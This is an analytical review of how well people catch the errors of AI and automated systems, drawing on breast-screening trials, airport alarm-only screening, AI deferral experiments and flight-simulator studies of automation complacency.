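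Outside medicine, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI models on the same 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people, voting by plurality without help from an AI, were right on 62.5% of all the questions but only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. At that rate, they would correct 367 of every 1,000 model errors, rather than the 625 their overall accuracy suggests.

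People's errors correlated at 0.41 with those of an AI, while Sonnet's and Gemini's correlated at 0.60 with each other, so a person may add something that a second AI would not. But when people saw a list of Sonnet's suggested answers first, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself. Shi and colleagues did not treat this comparison as proof of cause and effect. They also chose questions on which AI models did fairly badly, so the figures may not carry over to an AI that makes one error in 1,000.

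A second look helps most with mistakes that happen by chance. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so someone who overlooks one may well see it the next time. They miss faint targets more consistently. If an AI catches most of the clear targets, a larger share of the remaining targets will be faint, and asking the same reviewer to look twice will help less.

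People may also become too confident when an AI agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own although both rest on the same evidence. If she and the AI both judge a shadow on an X-ray harmless for the same reason, the AI's agreement adds little information but still makes her more confident. In a later model of the same problem, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a weak AI that mostly repeats what the person already knows makes her decisions worse than they would be if she worked alone. The paper recommends training AI to predict what people miss.

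### When the remaining errors cost more

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In the confirmation example, the number of remaining errors falls from 16 to 3, but total harm rises if those 3 are, on average, more than about 5.3 times as harmful as the original 16.

Cancers in the scans that an AI clears may be somewhat more dangerous than the others. In the Norwegian data, when the AI cleared 70% of scans, 36% of the invasive cancers in the cleared scans were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking and usually the fastest-growing kind, compared with 23% in the remaining scans. The AI was not necessarily worse at recognizing dangerous tumours, because most of the cancers in the cleared scans were interval cancers, and some of these may have grown only after the scan. This difference is also unlikely to outweigh a fivefold fall in the number of cancers missed.

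A translation system might stop making grammatical mistakes, which are common and mostly harmless, but still get a dosage wrong in one of every 1,000 leaflets. Its error rate would be very low, but the errors left for the reviewer to catch could kill someone.

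## What happens when people see only the cases an AI passes on?

In airport alarm-only screening, a screener sees a bag's image only if software has raised an alarm on it. She then decides whether to dismiss the alarm or have a colleague open the bag. The checkpoint's performance therefore depends on how many prohibited items the software misses and how well she judges the alarms.

Europe now certifies such software through the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that runs a common testing scheme for security equipment. The list ECAC (2026) published on 28 July has two systems that automatically detect prohibited items, both at Standard 1. SeeTrue's software was added in January and Smiths Detection's in April. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the Smiths approval covers alarm-only screening and followed national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

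ECAC's public list shows which systems passed, along with their scanner models, software versions and even the part numbers of their trays. It doesn't give a hit rate or false alarm rate for either system, or any information about how well screeners judge the alarms.

The United States is at an earlier stage. The Nashville demonstration in June 2026 was a field assessment that followed laboratory tests and a demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas, according to a PR Newswire announcement by SeeTrue, the manufacturer. SeeTrue calls the laboratory tests successful and says the aim is to make screening more efficient and more effective, but the announcement includes no figures on detection, false alarms or queues to support these claims.

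The missing false alarm rate strongly affects how rare real threats are among the bags the screener sees. Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains a prohibited item and the software catches 95% of them. If it also flags 10% of harmless bags, she sees about 105 false alarms for every real one. If it flags only 1%, she sees about 11. Her work could therefore resemble laboratory experiments in which targets are rare or ones in which they are fairly common, and outsiders can't tell which.

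Alarm-only screening also limits what a screener can notice by chance. Smiths' software flags a defined set of items. A screener who sees every image might stop a bag because it contains something odd outside that set, but she can't if the bag never appears on her screen. ICAO raises a related concern about skills that staff no longer use every day. If the software fails mid-shift, screeners may have to go back to reading every image, which some might not have done for months.

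Hospitals have published much more than airports, but their largest studies tested a milder use of AI than filtering. In the Swedish and German studies below, radiologists still read every mammogram, after an AI had sorted or labelled it.

### Sorted worklists in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

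Radiologists worked from separate lists for single and double reading and could see the AI's scores. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious spots after first viewing the scan unmarked. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

After the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported how many cancers the radiologists had found at each level of risk:

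| AI risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,077 |

The true frequencies are somewhat higher, because the table leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed.

Lång and colleagues created this contrast deliberately. They expected radiologists who knew how common cancer was in each group to become stricter with low-risk scans, preventing false alarms, and more willing to report cancer on high-risk scans, preventing misses. This agrees with the formula for the ideal criterion, which rises as targets become rarer. In MASAI, they thus tried to use the low-prevalence effect by encouraging strictness where there were few cancers to miss.

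Sending the second readings to high-risk scans also made cancer more common in a radiologist's work overall. About 0.5% of initial readings in the control group were of scans on which radiologists found cancer, compared with about 1% with AI.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The number of false alarms was almost the same (772 with AI and 765 without), and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

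The final results also cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

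The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial mainly tested whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and the results ruled that out.

A greater willingness to report cancer would not by itself explain the higher hit rate, because false alarms would have risen too. The published rates give a d′ of about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without it, so radiologists and software together were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

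The measured gap in hit rates may understate the real one. Adding interval cancers to those found at screening gives about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Because the groups were assigned at random, the AI group is unlikely to have had 65 more cancers. The control group probably had others that had not yet been found, which its 73.8% hit rate doesn't count as misses. Some of them might never have caused harm, so finding them is not necessarily a benefit.

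These results don't show how the mix of cases affected the radiologists, because the AI group differed from the control group in its sorted lists, visible scores, marks on the images, number of readers and instruction about the top 1%. The marks alone could explain many of the extra cancers detected. The radiologists did not simply follow the AI, since they called back only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%.

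Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI as the trial went on. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. In the full trial, they found 29% more. Subtracting the early counts from the full-trial counts leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 or so women, an increase of more than half. With so few cancers, the difference between the early and late results could easily be chance.

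It is also unclear whether the intended strictness led radiologists to miss any cancers among scans that scored 1 to 7. They found six, but interpreting that number requires knowing how many two radiologists would have found on similar scans with no score. The published results don't allow that comparison because the AI didn't score the control group's scans during the trial. Lång and colleagues planned to store the images for later analysis with newer software, which would make the comparison possible.

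### Scans tagged "normal" in Germany

The German PRAIM study includes a comparison of this kind, because its AI assessed every scan but showed the results only to radiologists who used a particular viewer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used that viewer, and in the control group if neither did.

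The AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, and radiologists who used the viewer saw the tag in their worklist before they opened the scan. The published counts allow a rough comparison of what happened to these scans with and without a visible tag:

| Scans tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women called back, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
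| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

If the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, it would have found about 36 among its tagged scans instead of 20. The tag may therefore have led radiologists to miss some. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to just under 1, so the difference could be due to chance, but that is not very likely.

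If the tag had made radiologists stricter, however, they should have called back fewer women, but they called back slightly more. The two groups may have differed to begin with, because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences among the radiologists or the women they screened. In more than half of the AI group, the second radiologist also worked without the viewer and so had no tag to rely on. I would treat the 16 missing cancers as a reason to run a randomized test rather than as a measure of harm.

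The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for scans the AI considered highly suspicious. The normal tag might have lowered radiologists' quitting threshold, so that they stopped searching sooner. But scans that look normal to an AI are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

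The mean reading time was 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for the rest. These means compare two kinds of scan, not reading with and without AI. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* incorrectly presents them as a 43% fall in the median reading time, as if AI had sped up the work.

Some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans as a separate batch. The AI viewer had a tab that showed only these scans, one after another, for faster reading. Radiologists told the researchers that they sometimes read all of them there, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly for convenience, because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at the same time. While working through the tab, they were reading only scans from a group in which radiologists found about one cancer per 7,700 scans.

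This habit also put a larger share of the suspicious scans into the control group, which would have made the AI group look worse at finding cancer. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given their tag and the pair of radiologists who read them. After this correction, the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The callback rate was about the same in both groups.

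Much of that gain may come from the study's other feature, a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. A radiologist first read such a scan without any marks. If she judged it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and the suspicious region, and prompted her to reconsider.

Radiologists saw this alert on 2,233 scans and accepted it on 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 callbacks and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

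The normal tag appeared before the radiologist looked at the images, so it could have discouraged her from searching, whereas the safety net appeared only after she had reached a decision. PRAIM's higher detection rate reflects the combined effect of both features. The safety net clearly helped radiologists find more cancers, but the normal tag may have led them to miss a few.

Eisemann and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and callbacks would have been 15% lower. Reading these scans found 20 cancers but led to 1,885 callbacks of women without cancer. At 39 seconds per scan, reading them all once took almost 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found.

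That calculation is a fair argument for leaving the scans unread, but it includes only the cancers that radiologists found. If the tag made them less careful, a careful reader would have found more than 20, and reading the scans would be more useful than it appears. Interval cancers over the following two or three years should show how many cancers the scans contained, though some of these will have grown only after the scan.

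### A second look at the AI's alarms in Scotland

In GEMINI, a 2023 study in the Aberdeen area, reviewers came closest to seeing only the cases an AI flagged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how the study tested an AI on scans from 10,889 women. Two radiologists or other trained readers read each scan as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to call the woman back but the AI would have done so, two or three senior readers looked at the scan again, with the regions the AI had marked as suspicious outlined.

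There were 1,345 of these scans, or 12.4% of the total. The senior readers dismissed 96% of the alarms, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed.

An AI had flagged every scan in this pile, but the panel found cancer in only one in 122, a slightly lower rate than the one in 93 women for the study as a whole. The usual readers had already removed the scans in which they recognized cancer, leaving mostly false alarms. The AI's place in the sequence matters as much as its accuracy. If it had sorted the scans before anyone read them, the flagged pile would have contained most of the 106 cancers the usual readers found.

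The panel dealt with 63% of the alarms within 30 seconds each, often because an earlier mammogram showed the same feature unchanged. Even in these quick reviews, it called back seven women and found three cancers. Reviewers can apparently reject many alarms in a row and still recognize some real ones.

The number of cancers the panel failed to recognize is unknown because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not complete. The conditions were also favourable. The panel was senior, had instructions to call women back even for subtle changes, and saw about six alarms a day on average over the study. An airport screener with a queue works under very different conditions, though most of her alarms are also false.

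### What simulations leave out

GEMINI's larger claims are based partly on simulation. Its main proposal combines the extra look at AI alarms with letting the AI replace the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a scan is normal. This would find 10.4% more cancers and save up to 31% of readings. But no readers worked under the replacement arrangement. De Vries and colleagues calculated its results from decisions readers had made under the ordinary system, and they acknowledge that this assumes a change in workload would not affect performance.

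Most of the evidence in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which combined 13 studies and about 1.03 million scans, rests on the same assumption. Where an AI decided how many people should read a scan, or whether anyone should, screening found almost the same number of cancers as usual (1.02 times as many, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07). Callbacks fell by 11%, and in most of these studies initial readings fell by 44% to 70%.

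Of the five studies behind these results, MASAI was the only one in which radiologists read scans that an AI had sorted. The others were simulations. One of them, a 2019 American study by Adam Yala and colleagues, counted every scan below a cut-off as normal and kept the radiologist's original decision on the rest, and 172 of 173 cancers remained. But the radiologists had made those decisions while reading the full, unsorted set of scans. The simulation therefore could not show whether they would search longer or report more readily after an AI had removed the obvious negatives, or whether they would grow careless because they trusted the AI.

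The close agreement between the five studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to the meta-analysis, each research team set its cut-off so that the usual number of cancers would still be found, so the results were bound to be similar.

An AI can give radiologists an unusual mix of cases even when it doesn't screen any out. In another common design, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists who read each scan, and a further radiologist settles any disagreement. In two large simulations, this almost quadrupled the number of disagreements. The radiologist who settles them sees only scans that a colleague and the AI read differently, so her performance on ordinary scans may be a poor guide to her performance on these.

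None of these studies isolates the effect of prevalence on the reader. A hospital could do so by adding the same test scans, some with cancer, to the ordinary worklists of some radiologists and the high-risk worklists of others. It would hide the AI's scores and marks and have each radiologist read alone. Any difference in how radiologists handled the test scans would then come from the cases around them. The hospital could also show the scores to a third group to measure how much of the effect depends on knowing the risk.

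### When deferral changes the mix

The closest thing to such an experiment is *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), which used galaxies to study AI that defers the cases it finds difficult to a person. Designers of these systems commonly assume that the person is equally accurate whichever cases the AI sends. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether deferral skews the mix of cases and whether a skewed mix changes people's answers.

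They first examined three deferral methods. One defers a case when the AI's confidence is low, another compares that confidence with a prediction of how likely a person is to be wrong, and a third trains the AI and the deferral rule together. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was as rare among the images the AI sorted as in the training images, roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred images would show it.

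That might help a radiologist, because the condition would be four or five times as common in her pile as before. The mammography model described earlier did not make cancer more common in the pile, since cancer was about equally common on the scans it was certain about and the scans it was uncertain about. Whether deferral makes targets more common seems to depend on the AI and its training.

The skew can be much larger. In two other datasets, one of galaxy images and one of tweets that might contain hate speech, the researchers removed most examples of one class from the training data. That class's share of the deferred cases rose from around half to about 90% with most of the methods, although one method reached only 67% on the galaxies. The test was artificial because it made the class rare in training but not equally rare in the cases the AI had to sort. Something similar could happen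 if a hospital bought an AI trained on patients very unlike its own.

For the experiment on people, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 volunteers online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each person saw 150 galaxies that an AI had deferred, and classified each as "smooth" or "non-smooth" (having visible features such as spiral arms). The researchers randomly assigned each person a mix in which 90%, 50% or 10% of the galaxies were smooth. The instructions did not mention the mix, and participants never learned whether their answers were right.

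| Mix of galaxies | Correct on smooth | Correct on non-smooth | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the overall accuracies.)

People did worse on whichever class was common, the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts. Overall accuracy fell by about ten points in both skewed groups because they saw mostly that class. On the rare class, they did at least as well as people who saw an even mix, and they did reliably better when the rare galaxies were non-smooth.

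Prevalence mostly changed people's criterion for answering "smooth", with c at 0.39 when smooth galaxies were common and −0.21 when they were rare. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. Their ability to tell the classes apart changed fairly little. With smooth galaxies as the targets, d′ was about 1.39 when they were common, 1.36 with the even mix and 1.19 when they were rare.

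Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is a "test-taker's effect". A student who has answered "A" to six questions in a row may doubt the seventh "A" because she expects the right answers to be spread more evenly. Participants may likewise have expected a balanced mix and changed correct answers to break up long runs. As evidence, the researchers report that when people in the skewed groups switched from one answer to the other, the new answer was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. There was no such decline in the balanced group.

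This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the decline would appear even if people paid no attention to their previous answers. When 90% of galaxies are smooth, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth". So the switch that ends it is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong because few galaxies are non-smooth. Shorter runs more often end in a switch to "smooth", which is nearly always right. If answers were completely independent and had the accuracies in the table, switches would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and about 43% after five identical ones. Pesenti and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't adjust for which answer people switched to.

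The lack of feedback is a simpler explanation. In Lyu and colleagues' dot experiment, people without feedback became more willing to report a colour when it was rare, while people with feedback became less willing. Pesenti and colleagues gave no feedback and also found that people became more willing. They do not discuss this research, although its explanation is close to theirs. In both, people notice how often they have given an answer and adjust towards the share they expected.

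The match is not exact, because Levari's students changed their judgments only after the share of blue dots changed, whereas each person's mix of galaxies stayed the same throughout. However, the galaxy participants saw six examples of each kind before they began, which could have suggested an even split. A new experiment could test the explanation directly by giving feedback to half of the participants. If that half started to miss the rare class instead, the lack of feedback would be the main reason for the original result.

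Each galaxy also sat in the middle of its picture, so volunteers could hardly overlook it, though they could still misjudge it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an airport screener who has to find a knife among chargers and shoes, or a radiologist who knows from experience that cancer is rare. It is more relevant to someone who classifies short items without feedback, such as a moderator who receives the posts that an AI could not decide on. If most of those posts are harmless and nobody has told her so, she may start to remove acceptable ones.

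## Do people catch the mistakes of an AI that is usually right?

When an AI answers every case and a person checks its answers, the targets she is looking for are the AI's mistakes, which are rare if the AI is good. Psychologists began studying this kind of checking decades ago by asking people in flight simulators to notice when an automatic system failed.

### Gauges in a flight simulator

In the classic experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored the gauges and corrected any malfunctions it detected. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the software's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between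 high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had a constant detection rate caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose software varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version of the experiment with 24 people. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The software caught 14 malfunctions (87.5%) at the high setting, leaving two to the person, and nine (56.25%) at the low setting, leaving seven. Whenever it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted. After the first 40 minutes, people whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate stayed low for people whose software had constant reliability.

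People seem to have overlooked the failures because the software behaved the same way all the time, not because failures were rare. The two constant groups did not differ significantly, although one had three and a half times as many failures to catch. The constant group at the low setting had to catch 14 failures every 20 minutes, and it caught a smaller share of them than people with varying software, who had to catch nine on average. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people who use a machine that behaves consistently form an opinion of it early on and then stop revising it.

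Rarity could still have an effect, because the experimenters divided 24 people among four arrangements and could easily have missed it. Even at the "high" setting, the software missed one malfunction in eight, so few people would call it usually right.

The other tasks also mattered. When people in the 1993 study only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. In the 1992 version, the experimenters told people to focus on steering and fuel because software was handling the gauges, so people who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions, although they had also been warned that the software was not completely reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, also gives attention the central role and concludes that experts become complacent as well as novices. A doctor who glances at an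 AI's reading between patients is like the busy participants, while a translator who checks machine translation all day is more like those who only watched the gauges.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off, so people had to catch every malfunction themselves. Those who had worked with software of constant reliability got better at this but still did worse than the others, so the sudden rise in errors restored only some of their attention.

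### Systems that almost never fail

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested software that failed about as rarely as real aircraft systems do. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they monitored several displays for failures. They monitored very poorly at realistic levels of reliability. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and detected fewer failures. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worst on the displays that took the most thought to read.

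We would expect these results if rarity makes people miss a machine's failures. But trust rose together with reliability, so the results can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of trust. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on what appear to be the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust in automation and used it more often monitored worse overall. These people did not necessarily see fewer failures than anyone else, which suggests that trust has an effect of its own.

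In the second study, Bailey also tested whether people noticed a single failure in three sessions. A target can hardly be rarer than that, but each person provides only one hit or miss, so estimating a hit rate takes many people. In another flight simulation where the automation failed once, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Time on task may explain this, but so may expectation, because someone who has watched the automation work for 25 minutes has more reason to expect no fault than someone who has watched for five.

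Other experiments have had mixed results. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared three patterns of reliability in a flight simulation with 120 non-pilots and found more complacency when reliability was constantly high. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a study of about 190 people, those who received more reliable advice rejected wrong advice about as often as those who received less reliable advice. The only sign of a difference was among people given the most transparent version of the advice, who rejected wrong advice slightly less often when reliability was higher.

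### Red boxes on mammograms

A gauge failure is a separate event that a person either notices or misses. On a scan, software can leave a cancer unmarked in two ways. It can mark nothing, or it can mark a harmless spot while the searcher still has to find the cancer elsewhere.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues trained 24 volunteers to recognize one particular cancer, then showed them 5,000 mammograms at 2% prevalence and 200 at 50%. On some scans, a red box imitated the prompts of detection software. 60% of the cancers had a box around them, 20% were on a scan with a box in the wrong place, and 20% were on a scan with no box.

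| Position of the box | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| In the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

Kunar and colleagues attribute the misses to over-reliance on the software, but the rarity of cancers could also explain them. At 2% prevalence, 3,750 scans had no box and only 20 of these contained a cancer, or one in 188. Another 1,190 scans had a box around harmless tissue, and 20 of those had a cancer elsewhere, or one in 60. A volunteer who ignored the software's reputation, and only noticed how often cancers turned up on each kind of scan, would have had good reason to search harder after finding an empty box than when there was no box. Volunteers did miss cancers more often on the scans with no box.

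The scans without a box are in effect scans the software has cleared, though they are mixed in with the marked ones. A person who relies on the missing box is acting on a correct belief that cancers are rare among unmarked scans, and that belief is hard to tell apart from trust in the software.

Weighting the three rows by the number of cancers gives an overall miss rate of about 11.5% at 2% prevalence. In the paper's first experiment, a different group of 24 volunteers searched for the same cancer at 2% prevalence without boxes and missed 10.2%. The comparison is rough, because that group saw 1,000 scans instead of 5,000. Still, software that correctly marked 60% of the cancers seems to have produced no overall gain, because people found more of the marked cancers but missed more of the others.

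In a later experiment in the paper, volunteers searched for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign, which is closer to a radiologist's task. This time, a misplaced box was worse than no box, and prevalence made no reliable difference. At low prevalence, the volunteers missed 24% of the cancers when the box was in the wrong place and 16% when there was no box. At high prevalence, they missed 25% and 14%. They also reported a mass on 47% of the healthy scans that had a box, compared with 32% of those that had none.

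In this version, therefore, wrong prompts misled people whether or not targets were rare. The prevalence effect may have been missing partly because the volunteers found the masses so hard to recognize. They reported something on a third of healthy scans, so they were not reluctant to say "present".

### Stopping after a false cue

Experimenters can more easily separate the effects of rarity and reliance if they hold the number of targets constant and vary only the accuracy of the cues. In an online experiment with this design, 163 people looked for a T among Ls, and a third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no cues. In a second group, a red circle marked the T in 75% of the displays that had one and marked an L in the other 25%. In a third group, the circle marked the T in 25% of these displays and an L in 75%. The circle also appeared around an L in half of the displays without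 a T.

People with reliable cues found more Ts overall (78%) than people with unreliable cues (67%) or with none (63%). But when the cue circled an L, those with reliable cues found only 42% of the Ts, compared with 62% and 63% in the other groups. They also gave up sooner on displays with a false cue and no T, searching for 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for people with unreliable cues.

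So a better aid helped people overall but made them worse at catching its mistakes. The aid's mistakes were rarer for this group than for the others, while the targets were no rarer. This is therefore one of the few visual experiments to directly vary how often a machine makes errors.

Stopping early was partly sensible. When the circle was around an L, there was a T elsewhere in the display 20% of the time with reliable cues and 43% of the time with unreliable ones, which missed the T more often. People did not know these figures, but when asked to estimate them, those with reliable cues gave lower numbers. They had apparently learned that there was less to find outside the circle, so they spent less time looking there, just as Wolfe's volunteers spent less time searching when tools were rare.

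### Messages that say "cancer absent"

A bright box on a scan also draws the eye, so some of its effect could come from distraction. To remove that distraction, Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a line of text beside the scan. Each of their four experiments had 36 to 39 students. One scan in ten contained a cancer, and the simulated software was correct on two-thirds of the scans.

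In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In the other two, the remaining scans also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Students generally missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them, and the gap was larger when every scan had a message. They also missed more cancers overall in those two experiments.

The explicit "Cancer Absent" message seems to have discouraged students from reporting cancer, even though it gave them no new information. Among the scans that the software did not flag, 10 out of 190 contained a cancer, whether it labelled them "absent" or left them blank, so rarity can't explain the effect of the extra messages. This is relevant to the German screening study, where radiologists saw a "normal" tag on more than half of the scans.

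The gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger when the alert read "Cancer Present" than when it read "Cancer Likely". But students missed the fewest cancers overall when they saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious scans and nothing on the rest. In the experiment that showed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious scans only, students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this reversal. All four experiments used the same scans, and "Cancer Likely" did not have that effect when every scan had a message.

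### When the AI misses the cancer

Those volunteers were not radiologists. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they judged the same mammograms with a commercial AI, which marked suspicious regions and gave each a score of up to 100.

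Of the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

Readers' false alarm rate on the 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked also fell, from 79% to 61%, whereas it should have risen if they had simply followed the AI. Both changes show readers becoming less willing to call a woman back. The AI's scores may have caused this, because a low score can be reassuring even when it comes with a mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy scan on which the AI marked three regions and scored them 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this scan without AI, but only two did with it.

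All the readers worked without AI first, so anything else that made them stricter six weeks later would look like an effect of the AI. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help to identify the cause. If they found fewer of those too, they had become stricter in general. If they found as many or more, the lack of AI marks probably explains why they missed more of the other cancers.

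The eye tracking showed only small changes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The conference abstract by Taib and colleagues reports that fixations also became about 0.02 seconds shorter on the healthy scans that the AI had marked, but AuntMinnie instead reports this change for the cancers that the AI had missed. We can't tell from these averages whether readers never looked at the tumours they missed, or looked at them and decided that they were harmless.

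The study also did not test rare errors, because Taib and colleagues chose the scans so that the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60. Two-thirds of the scans showed cancer. Experienced readers missed many of the cancers that the AI missed, even though its mistakes were common. In a clinic, months of evidence that the AI is usually right could make them rely on it more.

The choice of scans also explains how AI can look harmful here and helpful elsewhere. In 2025, Gommers and another group of colleagues, who also tracked radiologists' eyes, found that AI support improved performance. The average effect depends on how many cancers the AI misses. It missed 35% of the cancers in the English test, so if readers' detection of those fell by 32 percentage points, they would miss an additional 11% or so of all cancers. If an AI missed only 5%, the same fall would mean missing an additional 1.6%, which readers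 could offset by finding 1.7 percentage points more of the cancers that the AI marks. An AI can therefore improve screening overall while making readers much worse at catching its mistakes.

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set their AI to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false prompts. They also want no increase in the number of prompts, since readers took 34 seconds over a scan with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over one with none. These two aims conflict for any given AI, because lowering the score at which it marks a region will catch more cancers but also put more marks on healthy scans.

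### An AI second reader when targets are rare

Wolfe's laboratory has studied the effect of withholding the AI's judgement until the person has answered. *Project 3 Example*, a study registration by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where he works, describes the task. Observers see an array of coloured shapes and decide from the predominant colour whether it is "bad" or "not bad". A simulated AI judges the same array and alerts the observer only if their answers differ. The observer can then keep or change her answer.

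In two earlier experiments of this kind, people did better with the AI than alone when half of the arrays were bad, but significantly worse when only 10% were bad.

The researchers' hypothesis is that when bad arrays are rare, the AI's comments have a low positive predictive value. The registration gives enough detail to check how low. The AI has a d′ of 2.2 and a criterion of 0.5, so it recognizes about 73% of bad arrays and raises false alarms on about 5% of the others. Suppose that an observer has the same d′ and a neutral criterion, and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, the AI is right this often:

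| Observer's answer | AI right at 50% prevalence | AI right at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| "Not bad" | 68% | 19% |
| "Bad" | 35% | 83% |

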